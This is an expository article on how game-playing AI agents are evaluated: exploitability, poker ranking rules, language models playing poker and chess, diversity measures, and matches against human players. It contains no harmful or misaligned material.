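Greenberg has both the highest return and almost the lowest exploitability, so gaining from weak opponents doesn't always conflict with being hard to exploit. It can adapt during the match, while a policy for a single round of rock-paper-scissors is limited to one mixture of moves.

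The uniform player, which follows the equilibrium policy, wins nothing from the bot that always plays rock, even though that bot is easy to beat. Yet the contest's own random bot ranks 17th of the 43 bots by combined score. Many of those below it win more on average but lose heavily to at least one opponent.

### Why a random player appears exploitable

The uniform player's true exploitability is zero. The estimate of 9.31 is too high because it is the maximum of a set of noisy estimates. Through luck alone, the uniform player's score in a single match has a standard deviation of about 26 rounds. Lanctot and colleagues averaged over the latest 50 evaluations. If each evaluation was one match, the standard deviation of the average is about 3.7 rounds.

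Some bots will therefore seem to beat the uniform player slightly, and others will seem to lose to it. The measure uses the highest of the 43 results, which by chance will typically be about 2.2 standard deviations, or 8 rounds, above zero. With 1,000 matches per opponent, the contest's random bot scored only 1.20.

The same upward bias affects every agent, though it matters most when the true loss is small. Evaluators can correct for it by using one set of matches to find the worst opponent and a fresh set to measure the loss to that opponent.

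### How much the worst opponent should count

The combined score gives equal weight to an agent's average result and its worst one. Lanctot and colleagues note that other uses may call for other weights, and the choice can change the ranking. If *w* is the weight on exploitability, Biopic scores 196.36 − 36.66*w* and Phasenbott scores 232.25 − 111.71*w*. Phasenbott therefore ranks higher when *w* is below about 0.48, and Biopic ranks higher when it is above that.

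The weight is easier to choose if it reflects the opponents the agent will meet. Suppose the agent plays a share *q* of its matches against its worst opponent and the rest against bots drawn evenly from the pool. Its average result is then (1 − *q*) × return − *q* × exploitability, which ranks agents in the same order as the combined score with *w* = *q*/(1 − *q*). Equal weights correspond to meeting the worst opponent in half of all matches, and a weight of 0.48 corresponds to about a third. Phasenbott is therefore the better choice for somebody who expects a few clever opponents and many weak ones.

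All these figures also depend on which bots are in the pool. As a check, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight learning programs to exploit each bot and kept the result of the most successful one. Average exploitability rose from 316, measured against the pool alone, to 420. On average, the pool-based estimate, which needs no extra training, was 75% of the one from the trained programs, so it is usable but too low.

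### Learning agents on the benchmark

The table below gives the best result for each kind of learning agent. The last two are from *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026), which returned to the benchmark with newer language models.

| Agent | Preparation | Return | Exploitability | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopRL | Trained against the 43 bots and a copy of itself | 258.0 | 11.0 | 247.0 |
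| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | None for this game | 201.0 | 45.8 | 155.2 |
| Regret minimiser | Self-play | 164.8 | 16.3 | 148.5 |
| Q-learning with a memory of 10 rounds | Self-play | −0.5 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| R-NaD | Self-play | −10 to −5 | 20 to 40 | −50 to −25 |
| Gemma 3 27B, a language model | None for this game | 193.2 | 67.2 | 126.0 |
| Programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Each new program written to beat the earlier ones | 159.8 | 37.7 | 122.1 |

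(Lanctot and colleagues print the combined score of Q-learning as +8.1, but their own formula gives −9.1, the figure that Hennes and colleagues use.)

Q-learning's figures are almost the same as the uniform player's. R-NaD, the method behind an expert-level agent for the board game Stratego, also learned to be fairly safe without learning to exploit anybody. We should expect this from methods that train agents only against themselves and aim for an equilibrium. The regret minimiser did better because it keeps adapting during the match. It tracks how well simple rules, such as "beat the opponent's last move", would have done so far, and shifts towards the ones that would have scored the most.

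PopRL came close to Iocainebot, but it had trained against the bots later used to test it. Lanctot and colleagues measured how much this kind of training helped a related agent. That agent won about 220 rounds per match when it had trained against all the bots, but only 120 to 130 when it had trained against 33 of them and played the other 10. PopRL's low exploitability may also reflect practice against these bots, so its combined score is not directly comparable with those of agents that had not trained against them.

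The language models had no such practice. In each round, the model predicted the opponent's next move from the history of the match, and the agent played the move that would beat it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla had almost the same average return as the 70-billion version (198.6 and 201.0), but its exploitability was much higher, at 165.4 compared with 45.8.

Hennes and colleagues also tried a more powerful method of improving the programs that Gemini wrote. It had the lowest exploitability of their variants, at 25.2, but a return of only 50.5. They explain that the method improves each new program against an equilibrium mixture of the earlier ones. Weak programs drop out of that mixture, so new programs gain little from learning to exploit them. No agent from Hennes and colleagues or Lanctot and colleagues matched the combined scores of the two contest winners.

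### Two rules for one poker competition

The organisers of the Annual Computer Poker Competition (ACPC) ranked programs by two rules. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) describes two tournaments in the first year, and IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament* explains the later versions. The **total bankroll** rule ranked programs by the chips they won from all the others. The **instant run-off** rule repeatedly removed the program that had lost most, leaving the strongest programs to play for first place.

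Total winnings and a run-off can favour different programs. If A wins 10 chips a match from B and 50 from C, and B wins 300 from C, B has the larger total, 290 to A's 60. But A wins the run-off, because C is removed and A beats B.

| Year and game | Total bankroll winner | Instant run-off winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, two-player limit | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| 2010, two-player no-limit | Tartanian4 | Hyperborean |
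| 2010, three-player limit | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |
| 2012, two-player limit | Slumbot | Slumbot |
| 2012, two-player no-limit | Little.Rock | Hyperborean |
| 2012, three-player limit | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |
| 2016, two-player no-limit | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017, two-player no-limit | Intermission | Intermission |

The winners differed in three of these eight events. The 2010 results (Computer Poker Research Group, 2010) are hard to compare because teams could enter a different program under each rule. The 2012 no-limit event is better evidence because Hyperborean's team entered a single program, which never lost a match and won the run-off. It came second on total bankroll because Little.Rock took more chips from the weaker entries, according to IEEE Spectrum.

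Teams knew the rules rewarded different things. Tuomas Sandholm, whose group built the Tartanian programs, told Card Player that it had sometimes used opponent exploitation specifically for the total bankroll event. But in the 2012 limit event, Hyperborean's bankroll version devised new strategies during play to exploit its opponents and finished only fourth. One of its developers suspected many of the opponents were close to equilibrium, which left little to exploit. Slumbot won under both rules with a near-equilibrium policy.

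Total bankroll and the run-off produced different winners at the 2016 ACPC only because of an error in the random seeds for the cards. Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reported that Baby Tartanian8 had won on total bankroll but come third in the run-off. The organisers later found the error, which had reduced the effective sample between the top programs to about two. After further matches, Baby Tartanian8 won the run-off as well.

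The total bankroll and run-off rules can pick the same winner but rank the other players differently. In the results announcement *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, PokerBot5 is second on total bankroll, within the margin of error of first place, but fifth in the run-off.

### Language models at poker

The same difference between large winnings and consistent wins appeared when language models played no-limit hold'em in Game Arena. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play 20,000 hands against each of the others, for a total of 900,000 hands, in matches of 100 hands. The researchers instructed the models to play close to an equilibrium by default and to depart from it only to exploit an opponent's habits. To make those habits easier to learn, they showed each model the full history of the match, including both players' private cards from every completed hand.

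The table gives average winnings in big blinds per 100 hands. The models were leading ones as of February 2026, so the results don't describe their successors.

| Place | Model | Winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | GPT-5.2 | +46.6 |
| 2nd | o3 | +29.7 |
| 3rd | Grok 4 | +27.1 |
| 4th | Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 |
| 5th | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 |
| 6th | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | +5.5 |
| 7th | DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 |
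| 8th | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 |
| 9th | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 |
| 10th | GPT-5 mini | −94.9 |

GPT-5.2 came first by either standard, since it also won 57% to 76% of its matches against each opponent. Grok 4 came third in winnings but won more than half its matches against only three of its nine opponents, including GPT-5 mini, which it beat 90% of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that Grok 4's winnings came from large margins against the opponents that suited it.

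GPT-5 mini came last by a long way, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. With about 200 matches per pair, the 55% could be luck, but the 65% almost certainly isn't. It doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 mini took chips from Gemini 3 Pro, since a few large losses can outweigh many small wins. (Gemini 3 Pro also folded unusually often, which can lose many matches by small amounts.)

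GPT-5 mini's losses also raised the other models' scores. Because one model's loss is another's gain, the other nine averaged +10.5, whereas they would average zero if they played only one another. The poker competition's run-off rule would eliminate GPT-5 mini first, so Grok 4 would no longer play the opponent it beat most often.

A model that never adapts can still win heavily from one that plays badly, so the winnings don't measure how much the models learned about their opponents. Since every match starts without any history, comparing the first 20 hands with the last 20 would be a better test of adaptation, although the opponent is learning at the same time. Hiding the history from one model in some matches would separate one model's adaptation from the other's.

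## Style and diversity of play

Measures of style and diversity describe how an agent plays and how much agents differ from one another, while win rates and exploitability measure how good an agent's results are. Researchers use "diversity" to mean at least three things, and an agent or a pool of agents can have one without the others.

### Three meanings of diversity

A single agent's play is varied if it doesn't always choose the same move in the same situation. The usual measure of this is entropy:

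$$H(s) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log_2 \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent chooses move *a* in situation *s*. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an entropy of 0 bits, a mix of 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors has 1.5 bits, and playing each move a third of the time has the maximum, 1.58 bits. This last policy is also the game's equilibrium, but in chess the policy with maximum entropy picks legal moves uniformly at random and loses to beginners.

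Entropy is a meaningful measure of an agent's unpredictability only when it is calculated separately for each situation. A poker agent that plays half its hands may look unpredictable when all its hands are pooled, even if it follows a fixed rule about which ones to play.

The other two meanings concern differences between agents. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) separates behavioural diversity, which is about moves and positions, from response diversity, which is about whom each agent beats. It notes that a slight difference in policy can make a huge difference to the result. A large difference in policy can also make little difference to the result. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors from *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), one player can also use a strong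 version of each move, which beats the ordinary version of that move and otherwise gets the same results as the ordinary version.

| First player's move | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Strong scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Strong rock | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Strong paper | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Scissors and strong scissors are different moves, but they have identical results against a pool of opponents that play only rock and paper. An opponent that plays scissors would reveal the difference. Response diversity therefore depends on the choice of opponents, just as a win rate does.

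### Diversity computed from results

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, wanted a measure that ignores differences with no effect on the outcome, as well as "agents that lose in new and surprising ways". As in Nash clustering, they first compute an equilibrium of the game of choosing an agent from the pool. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of choosing agent *i* in that equilibrium, and *a<sub>ij</sub>* is agent *i*'s average score against agent *j*, the pool's effective diversity is

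$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i \, p_j \max(a_{ij}, 0)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, each agent has an equilibrium probability of one third, so each of the three wins contributes 1/9 and the diversity is 0.33. If each agent beat the next only 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.2, the diversity would be 0.07. If one agent beats all the others, the equilibrium uses only that agent and the diversity is zero.

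Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, count every agent, including those that the equilibrium leaves out. Their measure, expected cardinality, comes from determinantal point processes, which physicists developed to describe particles that repel each other. Such a process selects a random subset of the pool in which agents with similar results seldom appear together, and two agents with identical results never do. The measure is the average size of this subset. If *M* is the payoff table and λ<sub>1</sub>, λ<sub>2</sub>, … are the eigenvalues of *MM*<sup>T</sup>, then

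$$\text{expected cardinality} = \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k}{1+\lambda_k}$$

For rock, paper and scissors the eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the result is ¾ + ¾ = 1.5. The table compares the two measures on five small pools. The all-rounder in the last row comes from an example that Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss, and it wins an average of 0.4 from each of the others.

| Pool | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality |
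|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1.50 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, a copy of scissors | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, the all-rounder | 0 | 2.15 |

The measures differ most on the last pool. Adding a fourth agent that plays unlike the others reduces effective diversity to zero, because there is then no reason to choose any other agent. But it raises expected cardinality more than any other change in the table except going from one agent to two.

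Expected cardinality has two weaknesses. It is not clone invariant, since adding a second scissors to a pool of rock, paper and scissors raises it from 1.50 to 1.67. It also depends on the units of the score, so counting each win as 10 points instead of 1 would raise the original 1.50 to 1.99. The measure is therefore useful for comparing pools only if they have the same scoring and no duplicates. Perez Nieves and colleagues confusingly call it a measure of behavioural diversity, although it uses only results. Liu and colleagues class both it and effective diversity as response diversity.

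Both measures serve mainly as training goals for methods that build a pool one agent at a time. Balduzzi and colleagues increase effective diversity by training each agent in the equilibrium only against agents that it beats or draws with, so that it builds on its strengths. This can fail in the game with the all-rounder. Once the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, the method trains rock against rock and scissors. The best policy against those two is rock, which averages 0.5, while the all-rounder averages 0.4. The same happens when the method trains paper and scissors, so it never finds the all-rounder, even though the all-rounder would beat all three. Training against the ordinary equilibrium mixture would find it at once. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that their method can produce many narrow specialists if every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares.

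### Why more diversity may not help

Yao and colleagues object more generally to measures based on results. Each agent's results against the pool of opponents form a row of numbers, and mixing agents averages their rows. The gamescape is the set of all rows a pool can produce this way. Yao and colleagues prove that a pool with a larger gamescape can be more exploitable, although earlier methods are designed to enlarge it.

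Their example uses the game with strong moves. The first player's pool contains scissors, strong rock and strong paper, and the opponents play rock, paper or an even mix of the two. There are two candidates for the next agent:

- Strong scissors has the same results against these opponents as ordinary scissors, so it leaves the gamescape unchanged.
- An agent that plays rock half the time and strong rock the other half scores +0.5 against rock and −1 against paper. No mixture of the existing agents has these results, so it enlarges the gamescape.

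Yet strong scissors is the useful addition. With it, the first player can use the three strong moves equally often and win an average of a third of a point per round against any opponent. With the other candidate, the first player can guarantee only a fifth of a point, the same as with no addition, because strong rock does at least as well as that candidate against every opponent. Including scissors among the opponents would only partly solve the problem, because the useless candidate would enlarge the gamescape as well as strong scissors.

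Rewarding unusual results can also teach an agent to lose on purpose, because a new way of losing counts as an unusual result. Yao and colleagues suspect this is why Liu and colleagues switched on their reward for response diversity only late in training.

Their alternative, policy space diversity, compares moves. It measures how far a new policy π is from the most similar mixture μ of the policies already in the pool:

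$$D(\pi) = \min_{\mu} \; \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)}\right]$$

The average is over the situations *s* that arise when π plays against the current opponents. During training, the new agent maximises its winnings plus λ × *D*, where λ sets the weight given to diversity.

Suppose a pool of rock-paper-scissors agents contains one that plays rock 80% of the time and one that plays paper 80% of the time, each playing the other two moves 10% of the time. A new agent that plays scissors 80% of the time and the other moves 10% each has a *D* of 1.36. An agent that plays each move a third of the time has a *D* of 0.20. An agent that plays 45% rock, 45% paper and 10% scissors has a *D* of zero, because choosing between the two pool agents with equal probability already produces that policy.

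Yao and colleagues judge a pool by the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture. Adding an agent with a positive *D* can never raise this exploitability, because every earlier mixture is still available. But it may not lower it either, and *D* doesn't measure the size of any drop. In the example, the agents that score 1.36 and 0.20 are equally useful, since either one lets the pool produce the equilibrium. A random player would also have a positive *D* in a pool of strong chess programs, but would probably contribute nothing. The training goal avoids such additions only because it also counts winnings.

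### Did diversity lower exploitability in practice?

The most common test uses a payoff table of 888 agents from AlphaStar's training, and the "game" is to choose one of them. Perez Nieves and colleagues report that rewarding expected cardinality gave the lowest exploitability of the methods they compared, using fewer than 50 of the agents. The methods without this reward stopped finding different agents, and their exploitability stopped falling. Yao and colleagues later got lower exploitability with policy space diversity than with effective diversity or expected cardinality.

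The experiment tests how quickly a method finds a good mixture of 888 agents that already existed. It does not test whether diverse training produces better StarCraft players. A standard linear program can also find the equilibrium of a table this size directly.

Leduc poker is a better test because the methods have to train new policies. Yao and colleagues varied the weight λ and measured the exploitability of the final pool, averaging three runs per weight.

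| Weight on diversity | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 0.590 | 0.403 | 0.356 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.664 |

Rewarding diversity in training made agents much less exploitable in two games, but they became more exploitable again when the reward's weight was too large. In one game, all the weights from 0.1 to 2 gave clearly lower exploitability than training without the reward, but a weight of 5 was no better than none. In the other, an artificial game where players choose points on a plane, exploitability fell from 0.409 without the reward to 0.017 at a weight of 2, then rose to 0.082 at a weight of 50. Yao and colleagues have no rule for choosing the weight in advance.

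In Goofspiel, two players with identical hands bid cards for a series of prizes. With five cards each, Yao and colleagues could compute exploitability exactly, and it was again lowest for the agent trained for policy space diversity. With eight cards, they could only play the final agents against one another. The agent trained for policy space diversity won 58% against one trained without a diversity reward and 64% against one trained for effective diversity. The agent trained for effective diversity won only 39% against the one trained without a diversity reward, so whether rewarding diversity helped depended on how it was measured.

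The eight-card results are weaker evidence, because the agents could all share a weakness that none of them exploits. Any predictable way of bidding in Goofspiel loses to a simple counter, such as bidding one card higher.

### A team of chess players

Diversity can also be useful when somebody can choose the right agent for each task. *Diversifying AI* (2023) describes a team of AlphaZero players rewarded during training for playing chess differently from one another. As a group, they solved twice as many difficult puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero. The players also specialised in different openings, and choosing a player to suit each opening gained about 50 Elo points.

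A team gets several attempts at a puzzle, which gives it an advantage even if its members aren't especially diverse. A comparison with a team whose members play more alike is therefore more informative, and the diverse team did better than that team too. The gain in Elo is perhaps more useful in practice, since a player in a real game has to commit to one move. That gain depends on having a good way to choose between the players, because picking one at random would give only their average strength.

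### Measuring style from recorded games

The measures so far need either a payoff table or access to the agents' policies. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, need only recordings of what was on the screen and what the player did. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to compress each screen into one of about a million codes, so that similar screens get the same code.
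2. Find the codes that appear in both players' recordings, and discard any that appear only once in either.
3. For each shared code *s*, measure the distance *W*(*s*) between the two players' choices of action. The researchers use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to shift the probabilities to turn one set of choices into the other.
4. Average the distances, weighting each code by how often it appears:

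$$d(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim A}[W(s)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim B}[W(s)]$$

The first average uses *A*'s frequencies and the second uses *B*'s. In an invented example, two drivers differ by 0.2 in how hard they accelerate on straights and by 0.1 in bends. If straights make up 80% of the shared situations for driver A and 60% for driver B, the two averages are 0.18 and 0.16, and the playstyle distance is their mean, 0.17.

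*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* defends comparing players only in shared situations, arguing that style is how players choose when they face similar options. Without this restriction, a driver on a winding track would seem more cautious than one on a straight track, even if both had the same driving style.

To test the measure, Lin and colleagues took a new recording of each player and checked whether its closest match among the older recordings came from the same player.

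| Game | Players | Correct matches | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS (racing) | 25 programs with different target speeds and amounts of random error | 70% | 4% |
| RGSK (racing) | Groups of 6 people | 93% to 99.8% | 17% |
| Seven Atari games | 20 trained agents per game | 80% to 99% | 5% |

Matching raw pixels scored only 4% in TORCS, because no two recordings shared an identical screen. The human results probably overstate how well the method works, since the researchers told the players to keep to a consistent style, such as driving on the grass. People who drive normally would be harder to tell apart.

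The distance ignores any situation that only one player reached, although getting into unusual situations can itself be a matter of style. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, therefore introduced a similarity score that takes these situations into account:

$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{s \text{ shared}} e^{-W(s)/\bar{W}}}{\text{number of situations that either player reached}}$$

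Here $\bar{W}$ is the average distance across all comparisons. Each shared situation adds at most 1 to the numerator, depending on how similar the players' choices are, and a situation only one player reached adds nothing. The researchers also combined coarse and fine versions of the codes. With these changes, they matched players correctly more than 90% of the time from 512 screens and actions, less than half of a typical game.

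The similarity score orders styles well, but a single value is hard to interpret. In TORCS, a program with a target speed of 60 had a similarity of 0.075 to another recording of itself, and 0.065, 0.061, 0.056 and 0.047 to programs with target speeds of 65, 70, 75 and 80, which is the correct order. But Lin and colleagues present the score as a probability of similarity, and 0.075 is oddly low for two recordings of the same driver, probably because short recordings share few situations.

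### The styles of language models

Game Arena provides simpler style statistics for language models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues noticed that all the models favoured the same opening in its chess games, the Sicilian Defence (1.e4 c5). This could distort the ranking if some models had memorised the opening better than others, so the researchers ran a second tournament in which each game began from one of 20 popular openings.

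The ranking of the 11 models hardly changed between the two tournaments. Only the top two, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, swapped places, and their ratings were within the margin of error in both. No model's rating moved by more than 75 Elo points, while over 1,200 points separated first from last. The ranking may have held because the opening had little influence on who won. Analysis with the chess program Stockfish showed that the models were roughly level in the opening and that gaps between them appeared in the middle of the game.

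The test was mild because each prescribed opening was only one move by each side. This prevented the models from always choosing the Sicilian, but they could still steer the game towards familiar positions afterwards. The result shows that the models' narrow choice of opening did not distort the ranking, though it doesn't show that their play is varied.

In poker, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues recorded how often each model chose to put money into the pot and how it acted before any shared cards appeared. The table shows six of the ten models, with their winnings in big blinds per 100 hands.

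| Model | Winnings | Hands played | Opens with a raise | Folds to an opening raise | Re-raises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 96% | 92% | 8% | 35% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 92% | 95% | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 83% | 88% | 23% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | −15.2 | 55% | 53% | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | −19.2 | 81% | 84% | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 90% | 98% | 21% | 18% |

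GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini both played nearly every hand, yet they finished first and last, with win rates 141 big blinds per 100 hands apart. Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 both made money, although Grok 4 re-raised more than four times as often. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues conclude that much of the difference in winnings may come from decisions later in the hand, which these statistics do not cover.

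Style was still related to winnings. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between the share of hands played and winnings is 0.54, and without GPT-5 mini it is 0.85. Playing many hands is generally right when there are only two players, so most of the models that did so also won more. GPT-5 mini also played many hands but did not play well, so a model can have this habit without being a good player.

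Comparing GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini situation by situation, as the playstyle distance does, would distinguish them better than overall percentages do. It would show what each model does with the same cards after the same bets. It would show only that the models play differently, not which one plays better.

### Is diversity a merit?

Variety in an agent's play can protect it from opponents who prepare. A chess program that always plays the same opening can lose every game once an opponent finds a line that beats it. If it chose at random among ten openings, and only one had such a flaw, it would lose that way in about one game out of ten. But variety is not a merit in itself, since a program that picks every move at random has the most varied play and is weaker than almost every other program.

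Exploitability already reflects this benefit of variety, so awarding extra points for variety would count it twice. Evidence from training suggests that diversity is also a poor substitute for exploitability in large games, where computing exact exploitability is infeasible. The Leduc agents trained with the largest diversity reward were the most exploitable, and the Goofspiel agent trained for effective diversity was the weakest of those tested.

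Diversity has a clearer value in a pool of test opponents. Within-population exploitability can only reveal weaknesses that some opponent in the pool exploits, so ten opponents that all attack in the same way may reveal no more than one does. The evaluator therefore wants response diversity, because an opponent that plays unusual moves adds nothing to the test if it beats only agents that the other opponents already beat.

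Some people want variety for its own sake, such as a games studio that may need twenty opponents that feel different to play against. Effective diversity would be a poor measure for the studio because it is zero whenever one agent beats all the others, however differently the rest play. The studio would do better to set a range of strength, discard the opponents outside it, and then choose the ones with the largest playstyle distances between them.

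## Playing against people and alongside them

Five of the six agents in Yin and colleagues' 2021 table became known through matches against people. People are demanding opponents because they can look for an agent's weaknesses and adapt between games. But this takes time, and most exhibition matches last only a few games.

### What a short match tests

At a tournament in August 2017, OpenAI's bot for one-on-one games of Dota 2 beat several of the world's best players. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), it won 10–0 against Arteezy and 6–0 against Sumail, who called it unbeatable. OpenAI then invited people at the tournament to beat the bot by any means they liked. In over 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit. One was to lure the bot's computer-controlled soldiers into a chase around the map until its undefended tower fell.

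The professionals had tested how well the bot played ordinary Dota, while the public tested whether anyone could find a weakness in it within a few days. A short match also measures strength imprecisely. OpenAI Five, the later five-player agent, beat the world champions OG 2–0 in April 2019, but two wins are compatible with a true win rate as low as 16%.

Speed and information also affect the result, and the terms of the best-known matches differed widely.

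| | AlphaStar, December 2018 | AlphaStar, 2019 online games | OpenAI Five, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| View of the game | All visible units at once | Through a movable camera | Everything its team could see at once |
| Delay | 350 ms on average | 110 ms, plus an average of 370 ms between observations | 217 ms on average |
| Actions | 277 a minute on average | At most 22 different ones in five seconds | Up to one per hero every 133 ms |
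| Part of the game | One race, one map | All three races, four maps | 17 of 117 heroes |

AlphaStar won its 2018 matches against the StarCraft professionals TLO and MaNa 5–0 each. Its bursts of useful actions were sometimes faster than either player's, and a burst in the middle of a battle can matter more than average speed. AlphaStar's average seems to have been lower than both players'. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) gives MaNa's average as 390 actions a minute and TLO's as 678, though TLO's keyboard settings inflated his figure.

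DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions rather than to speed or the wider view. Its main evidence was a version that had to move a camera as people do and reached almost the same rating on an internal leaderboard. That rating does not measure how well the version would play against people. MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition game, but one loss after seven days' training is not much evidence either.

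The professionals also had little chance to study their opponent. DeepMind drew its agents from a large pool without replacement, so what a player learned about one agent might not apply to the next.

For the 2019 online games, DeepMind agreed on the limits for AlphaStar with professional players and staff at Blizzard, the game's publisher. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server, after 30 games with each race. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, which made the rating fairer because opponents treated it as they would anyone else, but also kept them from preparing for it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play.

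A more recent proposal would limit the agent more strictly. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that his company's model Grok 5 play the best League of Legends team in 2026. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* reports that the model would see the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, and that its reactions and clicks would be held to human speed. The world champions, T1, accepted, but no result appears to have been published.

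### Four days of public games

OpenAI gave the public a better chance to find weaknesses in OpenAI Five by letting anyone play it online, as often as they liked, from 18 to 21 April 2019. The agent did not learn during the event, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, so a trick that worked once could work again.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that their agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Those wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, some of them before play had properly started. Without these, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. The 99.4% is a share of games, but GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* and one passage by Berner and colleagues present it as a share of people. Of the 3,193 teams that took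 part, 29 won at least once and the other 99.1% never did.

OpenAI Five's public record, unlike JueWu's, shows how the losses were spread across opponents. One team won 10 of the 42 games the agent lost. Press accounts disagree about the other repeat winners. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams each won three games in a row. But if 29 teams beat the agent, that would require at least 44 losses (10 to the first team, nine to those three and one to each of the other 25). With 42 losses, at most two other teams can have won three games.

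ONE Esports reports that the team with ten wins got them in a row by avoiding group fights, attacking along separate lanes, and using invisibility, which the agent handled badly, to damage buildings and escape. A team with an even chance in each game would win all ten only about once in a thousand tries, so the agent was probably the underdog against this team.

OpenAI's Greg Brockman concluded that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, since very few teams won twice even though players shared the agent's weaknesses online. But the average team played only 2.3 games, so most had little time to experiment. Four days of public play is still a short search for weaknesses, though a much better one than a match against OG.

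### Playing like a person

Human-likeness is how closely an agent's play, including its mistakes, resembles that of people, usually people of a given skill. By contrast, Tseng and colleagues call an agent human-robust if it avoids the mistakes people would avoid.

One way to measure human-likeness is to show the agent positions from human games and count how often it chooses the move the person chose. Researchers at the University of Toronto, Microsoft and Cornell built the chess program Maia (2020) to match human moves, training a separate network on games at each of several rating levels. Maia matches about half of human moves, more than programs that look for the best move. Its successor, Maia-2 (2024), uses one network for all levels and takes the players' ratings into account.

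Matching human moves can conflict with playing well. Suppose that in one position, 60% of club players make a natural-looking mistake, 30% find the best move and 10% play something else. An agent that always makes the mistake would match twice as many players as one that always finds the best move.

In the same example, an agent that chooses each move as often as the club players do would imitate them perfectly. Yet it would match only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 46%, of their moves, fewer than the agent that always makes the mistake. In positions where most people play well and a few blunder, an agent that always picks the most popular move would never blunder, so it would be stronger than the people it imitates. A better measure is the average logarithm of the probability that the agent gives to the move each person made, which is highest when the agent matches the true frequencies.

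AlphaStar shows that imitating people is a good way to start learning a complicated game and becomes a limit only later. A version that had only learned to imitate human games ranked above 84% of players, and training it to win raised this to 99.8%. During that training, Vinyals and colleagues still penalised AlphaStar for straying too far from human play, and they found the human data critical to its success.

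Judges can also guess which players are human. In the BotPrize, a contest in the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*, judges played against bots and people without knowing which was which. In 2012, they rated the two winning bots as human about 52% of the time and the real people about 40% of the time. Because the bots were rated human more often than the people were, the test must have partly measured the judges' ideas of how people play. Such a test needs real people among the players, because the bots' score would be hard to interpret without a human score to compare it with.

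### Playing with unfamiliar partners

In a cooperative game, an agent can do very well with copies of itself but very badly with other partners. Performance with unfamiliar partners is the average score an agent's team gets when its teammates are people or programs it did not train with.

Researchers often study cooperation in Hanabi, a card game in which the players try to build five stacks of cards in order, for up to 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own, and the players can give only a limited number of hints. Two copies of an agent can develop a private code in which, for example, a hint about red cards means "play your oldest card". A partner with a different code will misread the hint. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) reports that agents from separate training runs scored only slightly more than zero when they played together.

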